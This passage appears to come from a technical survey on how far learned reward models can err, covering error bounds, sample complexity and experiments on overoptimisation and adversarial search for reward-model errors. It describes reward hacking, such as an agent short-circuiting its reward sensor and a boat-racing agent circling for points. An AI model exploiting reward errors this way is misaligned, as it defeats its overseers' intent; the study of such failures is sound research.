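The average error is one millionth and the uniform error is 1. The best plan under R̂ is to reach the bad pair as quickly as possible and stay there. With γ = 0.99, an agent that starts ten steps away loses 81.4. The loss grows as the starting point gets closer, and an agent that starts in the bad state loses 90, the entire value of the best policy.

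Once the agent arrives, it takes the bad pair at every step, but that pair makes up only one millionth of D. K is therefore a million, and the bound on the loss is 200, twice the highest possible return. If R̂ were wrong by one millionth at every pair, the average error would be the same, but the loss could not exceed 0.0002.

Testing R̂ on data from D would probably not reveal the problem, since a random sample of 10,000 pairs has only a 1% chance of including the bad one.

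### EPIC

Average error changes when we rescale or shape a reward, as uniform error does. Gleave and colleagues use their lemma as a step towards a bound that avoids this, based on EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Skalse and colleagues later tested against STARC. To calculate it, first replace each reward R with

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

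where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to the first term, and the term −R(s,A,S′) takes it away again. The γΦ(s′) cancels in the same way, so every shaped version of a reward gives the same result. Next, find the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over D. Correlation ignores scale. The EPIC distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

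With the same K as in the lemma, Gleave and colleagues prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K × ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance)/(1−γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under D. The lemma supplies a factor of 2. Another 2 comes from the definition of the distance, which is half the root-mean-square difference between the rewards once both have the same size, and a factor of 4 comes from the transformation, which can make a reward up to four times as large.

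These constants make the bound loose. If ‖R‖₂ is 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is below 100 only when K times the distance is below 0.125. This requires a correlation above 0.969 with perfect coverage (K = 1), and above 0.9997 with K = 10. Skalse and colleagues also object to measuring the loss against the size of the reward, because the reward can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. They add that some of the results fail if D differs from the distributions used in the first step.

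EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, so one distance can apply to several environments, as long as D covers the policies that are optimal in each. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the error. If the environment later changes so that A is unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

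The choice of D still matters a great deal. In PointMaze, a simulated task in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward to several others, using data from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward. They designed one reward, Mirage, to be misleading. It equalled the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the maze, where it was higher than at the goal.

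| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial, from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

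On the expert's data, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. On random data, it looked better than the reward fitted to labels, even though training on that second reward produced a near-expert policy. Only the mixture of expert and random data revealed Mirage's error, because the expert half got past the wall and the random half then left the path to the goal.

The adversarial method trains a reward and a policy together. The policy from this joint training earned −5.4, while a fresh policy trained on the finished reward earned −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable in the states the first policy visited but wrong in the states a new policy explored.

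### Continuous spaces

When states are continuous, K is usually infinite. For example, a robot that parks spends all its time at one point, but a smooth distribution D assigns probability zero to any single point.

*Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 post by Langlois, gives an example of this. The state is a position on a line. The true reward is 1 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else, while the learned reward is 1 at position 0.999 and 0 everywhere else. The two functions differ at only two points, so the average error under any smooth distribution D is zero. An agent that optimises the learned reward stays at 0.999 and never earns any true reward.

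Gleave and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that R and R̂ are both Lipschitz, meaning that neither changes by more than some constant L per unit of distance. The error then changes by at most 2L per unit, so if it is large at one point, it is also sizeable nearby, where D can detect it.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a one-metre track, the rewards depend only on its position, L is 1 per metre and D is uniform. Unless the largest error, h, is close to an end of the track, it must be the top of a peak at least h metres wide at the base, which adds at least h²/2 to the average error. If the average is 0.01, h is at most 0.14, and the uniform bound with γ = 0.99 limits the loss to about 28. Reducing the average error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10, to 2.8.

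More dimensions make this worse, since a narrow peak takes up a smaller share of the space. In a cube with one-metre sides, an average error of 0.01 allows a peak of 0.53, and the bound on lost value is 105. Smoothness does turn a bound on the average error into a uniform one, but the uniform bound can be much larger.

The general Lipschitz version of the lemma is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2αe/(1−γ) + 4L × Σ γᵗ B(t)

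with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … Here B(t) is a relaxed Wasserstein distance from D to where a policy is at step t, taking whichever of π* and π̂ is further away. The relaxation is that each region of D may supply up to α times its own probability. We can choose any α from 1 upwards. A larger α allows shorter moves but multiplies the average error. If K is finite, setting α = K makes every B(t) zero and gives back the original lemma. On the one-metre track, the best α for an average error of 0.01 is about 7, and the bound comes out at 28 again.

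### Underrating and overrating

So far an error has counted the same in either direction, but the direction makes a large difference in the million-pair example. If the odd pair were truly worth 1 and R̂ assigned it 0, the average error would still be one in a million, but the agent would only miss the pair and lose at most 10.

The formula that measured the overlap between π* and π̂ already allows for this. Splitting it into two averages gives

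J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (u + o)/(1−γ)

where u is the average of R − R̂ under the occupancy distribution of π*, and o is the average of R̂ − R under that of π̂. Neither average uses absolute values. Langlois puts the two conditions in words: the learned reward must not substantially underrate what π* does, and it must not substantially overrate what π̂ does. Errors anywhere else are free, and so is overrating the best policy or underrating the chosen one.

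Langlois gives a second learned reward for the same line. It is 0.999 at position 1, 0.001 at position 0.999, and −10 at position 2. The uniform error is 10, so the standard bound at γ = 0.99 is 2,000. But the agent still goes to position 1 and stays there. It would do so even if the only route ran through position 2, because a single penalty of 10 is small next to a return of nearly 100. As long as π* does not need to visit position 2, u is at most 0.001 and o is negative, so the loss is at most 0.1. The uniform error of this harmless reward is ten times that of the reward that kept the agent at 0.999, and average error does not distinguish the two.

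We can check the condition on o by running π̂ and having people judge a sample of what it does. Checking the condition on u would require π*, but as before we can instead compare π̂ with a policy we already have. Langlois suggests using the policy of a person doing the task. If R̂ on average underrates the person's behaviour by 0.005 and overrates that of π̂ by 0.01, then π̂ is at most 1.5 worse than the person at γ = 0.99. This guarantee is weaker than one that compares π̂ with π*, but we could test it.

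The condition on π̂ is hard to meet because π̂ is chosen to maximise R̂, which favours states where R̂ is too high as well as states where the true reward is high. Suppose there are 1,000 options, all with a true reward of 0.5, and the errors in R̂ are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average absolute error is 0.04, but R̂ exceeds the true reward of the top-scoring option by 0.16 on average. With a million options, the average excess is 0.24. No value is lost in this example because the options are equally good, but an estimate of o from data collected before the optimisation would be far too low.

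In a comment on Langlois's post, Abram Demski calls uniform bounds very unrealistic for many cases. Demski thinks it is more realistic to assume that the average error is low but that errors are very large in a few situations, such as those where the agent can completely fool the proxy. Demski notes that a maximiser may well choose exactly those situations.

The data must therefore cover much more than good behaviour. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives guarantees for learned rewards in one-off choices. Its guarantee for greedy optimisation depends on how well the data cover every action that could be best under some candidate reward. Covering the best policy is enough only for a pessimistic method, which marks down poorly covered actions.

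Optimising less hard also helps. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a policy that starts from a given distribution over outputs and multiplies each probability by e^(βR̂), then rescales, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation. Its loss is at most

(β/2) × K × (variance of R̂ − R under the data)

where K now has to hold for the policies obtained from every blend of R and R̂. With β = 10, K = 10 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, this is 0.005, while the lemma for a single choice allows up to 0.2. The two are not quite comparable, because this loss includes a charge for moving away from the starting distribution. The errors enter squared, so small ones matter very little. But K tends to grow with β, and the advantage disappears as the optimisation approaches an exact maximum.

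### Concentrability

Researchers studying approximate value functions faced the same problem years earlier. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, pointed out that bounds based on the largest error had limited practical range, because most fitting methods minimise a weighted average of squared errors. Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, called it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require good uniform approximation over the whole state space.

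In this literature, a concentrability coefficient replaces K. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) defines c(m) as the largest factor, over all states and sequences of policies, by which the probability of being in a state after m steps can exceed that state's share of the data. The coefficient C is the average of c(m) over m, with weights (1−γ)γᵐ. If V̂ has an average Bellman residual of δ under the data distribution, the greedy policy for V̂ loses at most 2Cδ/(1−γ) on average over starting states. This bound closely matches the reward lemma. C covers every sequence of policies, so we can calculate it without knowing π*, but it can be much larger than a coefficient for two policies.

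Munos finds that C lies between 1 and N when there are N states and both the data and the starting state are uniformly distributed. C is 1 if every action moves the agent to a uniformly random state, and N if some policy sends every state to the same one in one step. Noise in the transitions helps keep C low because it stops a policy from concentrating the agent in one state, but C is also 1 in a deterministic MDP whose policies only permute the states.

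If the states form a chain, the agent can move only one place at a time, and each move works 90% of the time, then c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. At γ = 0.99, C is therefore at most 90.1, however long the chain is.

The same effect can rescue a version of the million-pair example. Put a million states in a line, let the reward depend only on the state, and let R̂ be wrong only at the far end, where the true reward is 0 and the learned reward is 1. Every other state is worth 0.9. If the agent is equally likely to start anywhere and its moves always succeed, π̂ walks to the far end, but from most starting points it arrives so late that the discounted loss is negligible. The far end takes up 100 times its share of the data, so K is 100 and the bound is 0.02. The actual average loss is 0.009. (An agent that happens to start next to the far end still loses 89.)

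This K of 100 comes from the occupancy distribution. The step-by-step K is a million, because every agent reaches the far end eventually. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) compares both kinds of coefficient for the optimal policy. The occupancy coefficient is never larger than the discounted average of the step-by-step coefficients, and it can be finite when that average is infinite.

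Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, improve on the coefficient in another way, by using the root-mean-square ratio between the two distributions instead of the largest ratio. Applied to a learned reward, the same idea limits the difference between the true and learned returns of a policy to

(1/(1−γ)) × (root-mean-square of d^π/D) × (root-mean-square of R̂ − R)

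with both root-mean-squares taken under D. Suppose a policy spends 99.9% of its time spread evenly over a million pairs and 0.1% on one of them. The largest ratio is about 1,001, but the root-mean-square ratio is only 1.4, since hardly any of the data falls on the pair that the policy favours.

Using the root-mean-square error does not tighten the bound in the original million-pair example. For an agent that starts at the bad pair and stays there, the coefficient falls from a million to 1,000, but the root-mean-square error is 0.001, a thousand times the average error. The product of the coefficient and the error is still 1, so the bound on the difference between the true and learned returns is 100, which is the actual difference for this agent.

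## Why learned rewards seldom carry a uniform guarantee

A uniform bound holds whichever states a policy visits, but engineers must first establish ε, which takes either a huge number of labels or strong assumptions about the reward.

### Labelling every pair

The most direct method is to label every state-action pair many times and average the labels. Suppose each label is a number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the true reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, the average of n labels is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With a million pairs, the chance that at least one average is off by that much is at most a million times larger. To keep this chance below 5%, it is enough that

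n ≥ ln(2 × 1,000,000/0.05)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01, this is about 87,500 labels per pair, or 87.5 billion in total.

A single pair would need about 18,400 labels, so covering a million pairs at once raises the number per pair less than fivefold. The total is so large because every pair needs its own labels. Bringing the average error down to 0.01 takes only about 1,600 labels per pair, even if the labels are as noisy as coin tosses. The largest of the million errors would then typically be about 0.06, which gives a loss bound of 12 at γ = 0.99, compared with 2 if the largest error were 0.01.

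A uniform guarantee is achievable in small problems. The household robot has only five state-action pairs, and any ε below 0.047 is harmless. About 1,200 labels per pair, or 6,000 in total, are enough to keep ε below that threshold with 95% confidence.

Language is at the other extreme. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Nobody can label each of them even once, so the learned reward has to generalise from the few that people label.

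### What training controls

Training looks for the reward model with the lowest average loss on the labelled sample. Learning theory then limits how far this average can be from the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives a typical bound. With probability at least 1−δ, the two differ by at most

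2 × (Rademacher complexity) + C × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

for every candidate model at once. Here n is the number of labelled comparisons, C is the largest possible loss, and the Rademacher complexity measures how well the candidates could fit purely random labels. With 100,000 comparisons, C = 1 and 95% confidence, the second term is only about 0.004.

This bound is uniform over candidate models, not over inputs, so it can't rule out a large error on one input in a million.

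Other recent theory has the same limitation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds the error in a reward model's parameters, but it weights the error in each direction by how much the data vary in that direction. In directions where the data don't vary, the bound is no tighter than the limits assumed for the parameters at the start. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that even a perfect fit identifies the reward only on the support of the reference policy, which is the set of answers the policy has some chance of producing. A language model usually gives every string a positive probability, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ won't appear in any dataset.

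### Spikes between the samples

Knowing that the true reward has a simple form, such as a neural network of known size, can still leave far too many possibilities for a uniform guarantee, as Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) show in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*.

In their setting, the unknown function is a ReLU network, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It has d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers of width up to 3d, and a limit c on the size of its coefficients. The learner knows all of this. It chooses m points, each possibly in the light of earlier answers, and sees the function's exact value at each one. It must then produce a function that is within ε of the unknown one everywhere, whichever network in the class that is. Berner and colleagues prove that this requires

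m ≥ (Ω/(32d))^d × ε^(−d)

where Ω depends on the size of the network and on the limit on its coefficients. With 15 inputs, seven layers, every coefficient between −2 and 2, and ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 10¹⁴⁵ samples.

The proof uses spikes, which are networks that are zero everywhere except inside one tiny cube. Even a small ReLU network can represent one. If the input space is divided into more than 2m such cubes, any m samples miss at least half of them. When the spike is in a missed cube, the learner sees only zeros and can't distinguish the network from one that is zero everywhere. Choosing the samples adaptively doesn't help, because every value is zero until a sample lands on the spike. Knowing that rewards lie between 0 and 1 doesn't help either, since a spike slightly higher than 2ε is enough.

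Such a narrow spike adds almost nothing to the average error. The number of samples needed for a small root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

The figure of 10¹⁴⁵ depends heavily on how steep the networks can be. If we limit the Euclidean size of each layer's weights to 2, instead of limiting each coefficient separately, and change nothing else, the formula's lower bound is only about five samples. Simple interpolation gives an upper bound of about 10⁷⁰, so the true requirement could be almost anywhere between the two. Berner and colleagues conjecture that both bounds can be improved. Their result is also a worst case, in which every algorithm fails on some network in the class, and they leave open whether algorithms fail on typical ones.

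Their experiments give some evidence about typical networks. They trained "student" networks on sampled outputs of "teacher" networks with random coefficients, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was clearly higher than the average, and with one input it seemed to stop falling as the number of samples increased. In one example with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 and the largest was 0.0027, because the teacher had spikes between the sample points. In a separate illustration, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as high. Because the experiments used at most three inputs, they can't show whether the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

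Uniform accuracy takes few labels when the reward is smooth and has few inputs. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre along a one-metre track, 50 evenly spaced exact labels determine it to within 0.01 everywhere. With distance measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the same accuracy takes 2,500 labels on a square with one-metre sides and about 3 × 10²⁵ on a 15-dimensional cube. Knowing more about the reward's form helps further. For example, if the reward is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, then m exact labels at distinct points determine it.

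### Rewards that are nearly linear

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each action, each label gives information about every action. With ten features and a million actions, about 1.75 million well-placed labels are enough for a uniform error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, compared with 87.5 billion if each action had to be labelled separately.

Real rewards are unlikely to be exactly linear. Even if some linear function is within ε of the true reward everywhere, a learner can need exponentially many trials to find an action that is within a small multiple of ε of the best. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that this holds even when the agent knows all the transitions and lacks only the reward. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and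 Weisz, 2019) adapts the argument to a single choice.

Suppose that one of a million actions has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. With about 11,000 features, we can give each action a feature vector of length 1 so that the inner product of any two different vectors is between −0.1 and 0.1. If we use the rewarded action's vector as the weights, the weighted sum of features is 1 for that action and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other, so it is within 0.1 of the true reward everywhere. Such a function exists whichever action has the reward, so knowing the features doesn't help the learner find the rewarded action. It has to try about half a million actions on average.

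This is consistent with the 2ε bound, by which optimising a reward with a uniform error of 0.1 loses at most 0.2 in a single choice. The bound applies to the reward that we actually optimise, not to the best reward that we could have learned. Anyone who had the right linear function would find the rewarded action immediately, but the learner knows only that the function exists.

If the learner accepts a larger error, the problem becomes easy. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for any set of features, about 4d ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen queries followed by a least-squares fit give a uniform error of at most

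ε(1 + √(2d))

With 100 features and ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 630 queries, however many actions there are. The fitted reward is then within 0.15 of the true one everywhere. The 2ε bound applies with 0.15 in place of 0.01, so the loss is at most about 0.30.

The factor of √(2d) comes from the way a fit extrapolates. The prediction for an untried action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, and some of the weights can be negative. If the errors in the observations happen to match the signs of the weights, they all push the prediction in the same direction. Choosing the queries well keeps the total absolute weight below √(2d) for every action. For some sets of features, this factor is nearly unavoidable, because finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

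½ × exp((d−1)/8 × (ε/δ)²)

queries. This is exponential in d unless δ is of order ε√d or larger.

If the learner is tested on the same distribution that supplied its n training examples, the mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the misspecification term ε². In sequential problems where the action values are nearly linear, however, Lattimore and colleagues' guarantee has an additional factor of 1/(1−γ)², which they believe can't be improved.

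How often this matters in practice depends on the features. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), by Van Roy and Dong, points out that the features in the hard example are uninformative, and argues that learning is efficient once the linear approximation is accurate enough. Du and colleagues think such problems may well arise in practice, since almost any choice of random features makes their example hard. But a trained network's features are not random, and may well indicate where rewards are high.

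### What comparisons leave open

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons instead of numerical ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x is

σ(R(x,y) − R(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z))

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, engineers choose the R̂ that makes the observed preferences most likely.

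The formula uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. We could add 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the reward of every answer to another without changing any probability, so no number of comparisons can bound the raw uniform error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that this ambiguity doesn't affect the optimal policy when the model gives a single answer to each prompt, because the model chooses the answer but not the prompt.

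The same ambiguity can do harm when actions affect what comes next. Suppose judges compare the household robot's actions only with other actions in the same room. Their choices would be equally consistent with a reward that is 1 higher for every action in the kitchen. Under that reward, cleaning earns 1.5 per step and sorting still earns 0.6, so the robot stays in the kitchen and loses 9.4. In a conversation, each answer affects the user's next message, so a constant added to the rewards for each prompt could steer the model in a similar way. Comparing whole runs from the same starting state solves this, because the choices then depend on differences in return.

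Ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). For example, if judges always chose the better outcome, their choices would reveal only the order of the outcomes. That is enough to pick the best outcome, but not to decide between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst.

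Real judges are somewhat random, and how often they choose the worse answer indicates how far apart the two answers' rewards are. When the difference is large, they almost never choose the worse answer, so this frequency gives little information about its size. For rewards between 0 and 1, suppose that a judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(10 × [R(x,y) − R(x,y′)]), where the factor of 10 sets a suitable scale.

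| True difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 950 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 1 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated preference probability divided by the slope of the logistic function σ. That slope shrinks exponentially as the difference in reward grows.

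If the difference is between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, misjudging its size doesn't change which of the two is better. It matters when judges compare two good answers only with a bad one. Suppose that the good answers have true rewards of 1 and 0.9 and the bad one has 0. The good answers win 99.995% and 99.988% of their comparisons, and telling these rates apart takes more than 100,000 comparisons for each answer. In a direct comparison, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. (Both figures are for a difference of two standard errors.)

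Chen and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that compares new answers with those of a recent version of the policy, updated at intervals, rather than those of a fixed and possibly much worse policy. Earlier guarantees for this kind of training needed a number of comparisons that grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, and some researchers had suspected that this was unavoidable. The new algorithm needs a number that grows only polynomially. But its guarantee covers only the quality of the final policy, so the reward could still be inaccurate for answers that the policy rarely gives.

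### Labels that are wrong in the same way

All the sample sizes so far assume that the labels are right on average. If they are not, the average of many labels approaches the raters' shared opinion instead of the true reward. If every rater scores confident answers 0.1 too high, the error on those answers is still about 0.1 after 87,500 labels, or 87 million. Because this error raises the scores of only some answers, it can change which answer a policy chooses, whereas an equal error on every answer would not. The policy can then lose up to 0.1 in a single choice, or up to 10 in total at γ = 0.99.

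Learning from behaviour has a similar problem, because the algorithm must assume how people's actions relate to what they want. Suppose a person cares about the future with γ = 0.99 but acts impatiently, as if γ were 0.8. In the robot's place, this person would clean the kitchen forever, since sorting is worth the walk only if γ exceeds 5/6. An algorithm that knows sorting earns 0.6, and assumes the person acts optimally with γ = 0.99, will infer that cleaning earns at least 0.594. Cleaning actually earns 0.5, and more demonstrations would not correct the error. A robot that optimises the inferred reward may then stay in the kitchen and lose 9.4.

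Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that even very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. However, they also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the error in the reward fell as the model of behaviour became more accurate.

The reward signal itself can also be corrupt. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose observed reward differs from the true one in some states. One example is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower and then observes the maximum reward. Another is an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed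 reward is always within ε of the true one, but decided against it because all of their examples violate this assumption.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can't reliably learn to do well without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible true reward function with values between 0 and 1, another gives each state 1 minus its original reward, and some corruption makes the observations identical in both cases. A policy that earns a total of G over t steps in one case earns t − G in the other, and the agent can't tell which case it is in. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

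Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct problems where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely, and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still lose almost everything. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.99 per step. The same is true of an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, because it can't find out which states are corrupt.

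Observing a state's reward from other states helps. If at most q states are corrupt and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than 2q different states, a majority of the observations must be correct. For example, with one corrupt state, three observing states are enough, so the robot could learn about the shower from the kitchen, the storeroom and the hall. This works for faulty sensors, where the error depends on where the agent is when it observes the reward. It doesn't work for a biased rater, who makes the same mistake about the shower wherever the robot is, so all three observations would be wrong.

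## What tests of reward models show about their largest errors

A test on finitely many inputs can miss a large error, as in the million-pair example, so it gives only a lower bound on the uniform error ε. For example, if one answer has a true reward of 0.2 and a learned reward of 0.7, then ε is at least 0.5.

Training runs also give lower bounds. Suppose a policy writes a single answer to each question, and training raises its average learned reward by 0.5 but its average true reward by only 0.1. The average error is then 0.4 higher on the new answers than on the old ones, so the largest and smallest errors must differ by at least 0.4. Both calculations require the true reward, which nobody has for real answers, so researchers use a stand-in.

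### Overoptimisation against a known truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

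With both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original distribution. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

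Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike the proxy's training data, where proxy scores are less closely related to gold scores. Ordinary optimisation was enough to reach those answers. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because if the errors were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, choosing by proxy score would still raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggested. Larger proxies were overoptimised less, but a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

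The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, and takes GPT-4's preferences as the truth. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, which has log d in place of the second d, also fits the results well.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192, grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data helped, but slowly.

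A simple model explains why growth might be so slow. Suppose the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, so that a comparison gives no information about any answer outside it. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so no method can do better than picking the best of 2M random draws. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, the gain is then at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

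All these experiments measure average scores, so the worst single error could be much larger than the gap between those averages. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not transfer to real settings, for example because the scores of different reward models are correlated. They also note that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

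### Training a fresh policy

In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues, one learned reward worked for the policy trained alongside it but not for a new policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the same failure in rewards learned from rounds of comparisons between samples of a policy's behaviour. They froze each learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

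One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a known true reward. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training improved the original policy but made the fresh policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared behaviour was already good, so the data contained little about how to get from bad behaviour, where a fresh policy starts, to good behaviour.

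The other test was a small grid of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so the data hardly covered the outer room, and the reward networks sometimes gave very high scores there. Some fresh policies did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed these failures, because the average had fewer extreme scores in the outer room. In both tests, ordinary optimisation found the errors. (Both also had simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at larger scale.)

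*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same test to rewards corrected with feedback, and the results are better. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the correction process had used, so the corrected reward was accurate enough only for a limited amount of optimisation.

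### Rewording the answers

Rewording answers gives a lower bound on a reward model's largest error without a gold model. Suppose a reward model scores the better of two answers 0.3 above the worse one, but 0.1 below it after both are reworded. If rewording doesn't change the true difference, the sizes of the errors on the four texts must add up to at least 0.4, so at least one is 0.1 or more.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) made 28 kinds of change to the questions and answers in RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The changes, which included paraphrases, typing errors and different formatting, were meant to preserve the correct ranking. The ten models tested were among the best on the original benchmark, where top accuracies exceed 95%. Accuracy fell for all of them, in some cases to below the 50% expected from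 guessing. Swapping the format of the final answers in mathematics questions reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

These changes came from a fixed list, so the study does not show how often an optimised policy would run into the same errors. But a repair tested by Wu and colleagues suggests that some of them matter in practice. They trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which also made it more robust to kinds of change it had not been trained on. On ordinary conversations, those other changes reduced a standard model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the retrained model's by 8.3. When each model chose the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge rated the retrained model's choice better in up to 59% of cases. However, retraining lowered accuracy on the original conversations from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, the retrained model was less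 accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes.

### Searching for bad answers

A deliberate search finds far more reward model errors than ordinary training does. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scored above average and another reward model scored very low. For comparison, they trained a policy on the target in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They counted a success when the target scored an answer above an alternative that the gold model or human judges rated higher.

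With a gold model as the truth, the search succeeded on 99% of prompts and ordinary overoptimisation on 8%. Many of the overoptimised answers in this experiment were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Bukharin and colleagues then targeted three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. According to human judges, the search succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, compared with 20%, 24% and 18% for ordinary overoptimisation. For these models and this amount of training, the policy mostly stayed where the reward was roughly right, even though much larger errors existed.

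The answers that fooled one reward model fooled the others only weakly or not at all. This is only limited reassurance, because the search looked for answers on which two models disagreed and would miss any error they shared.

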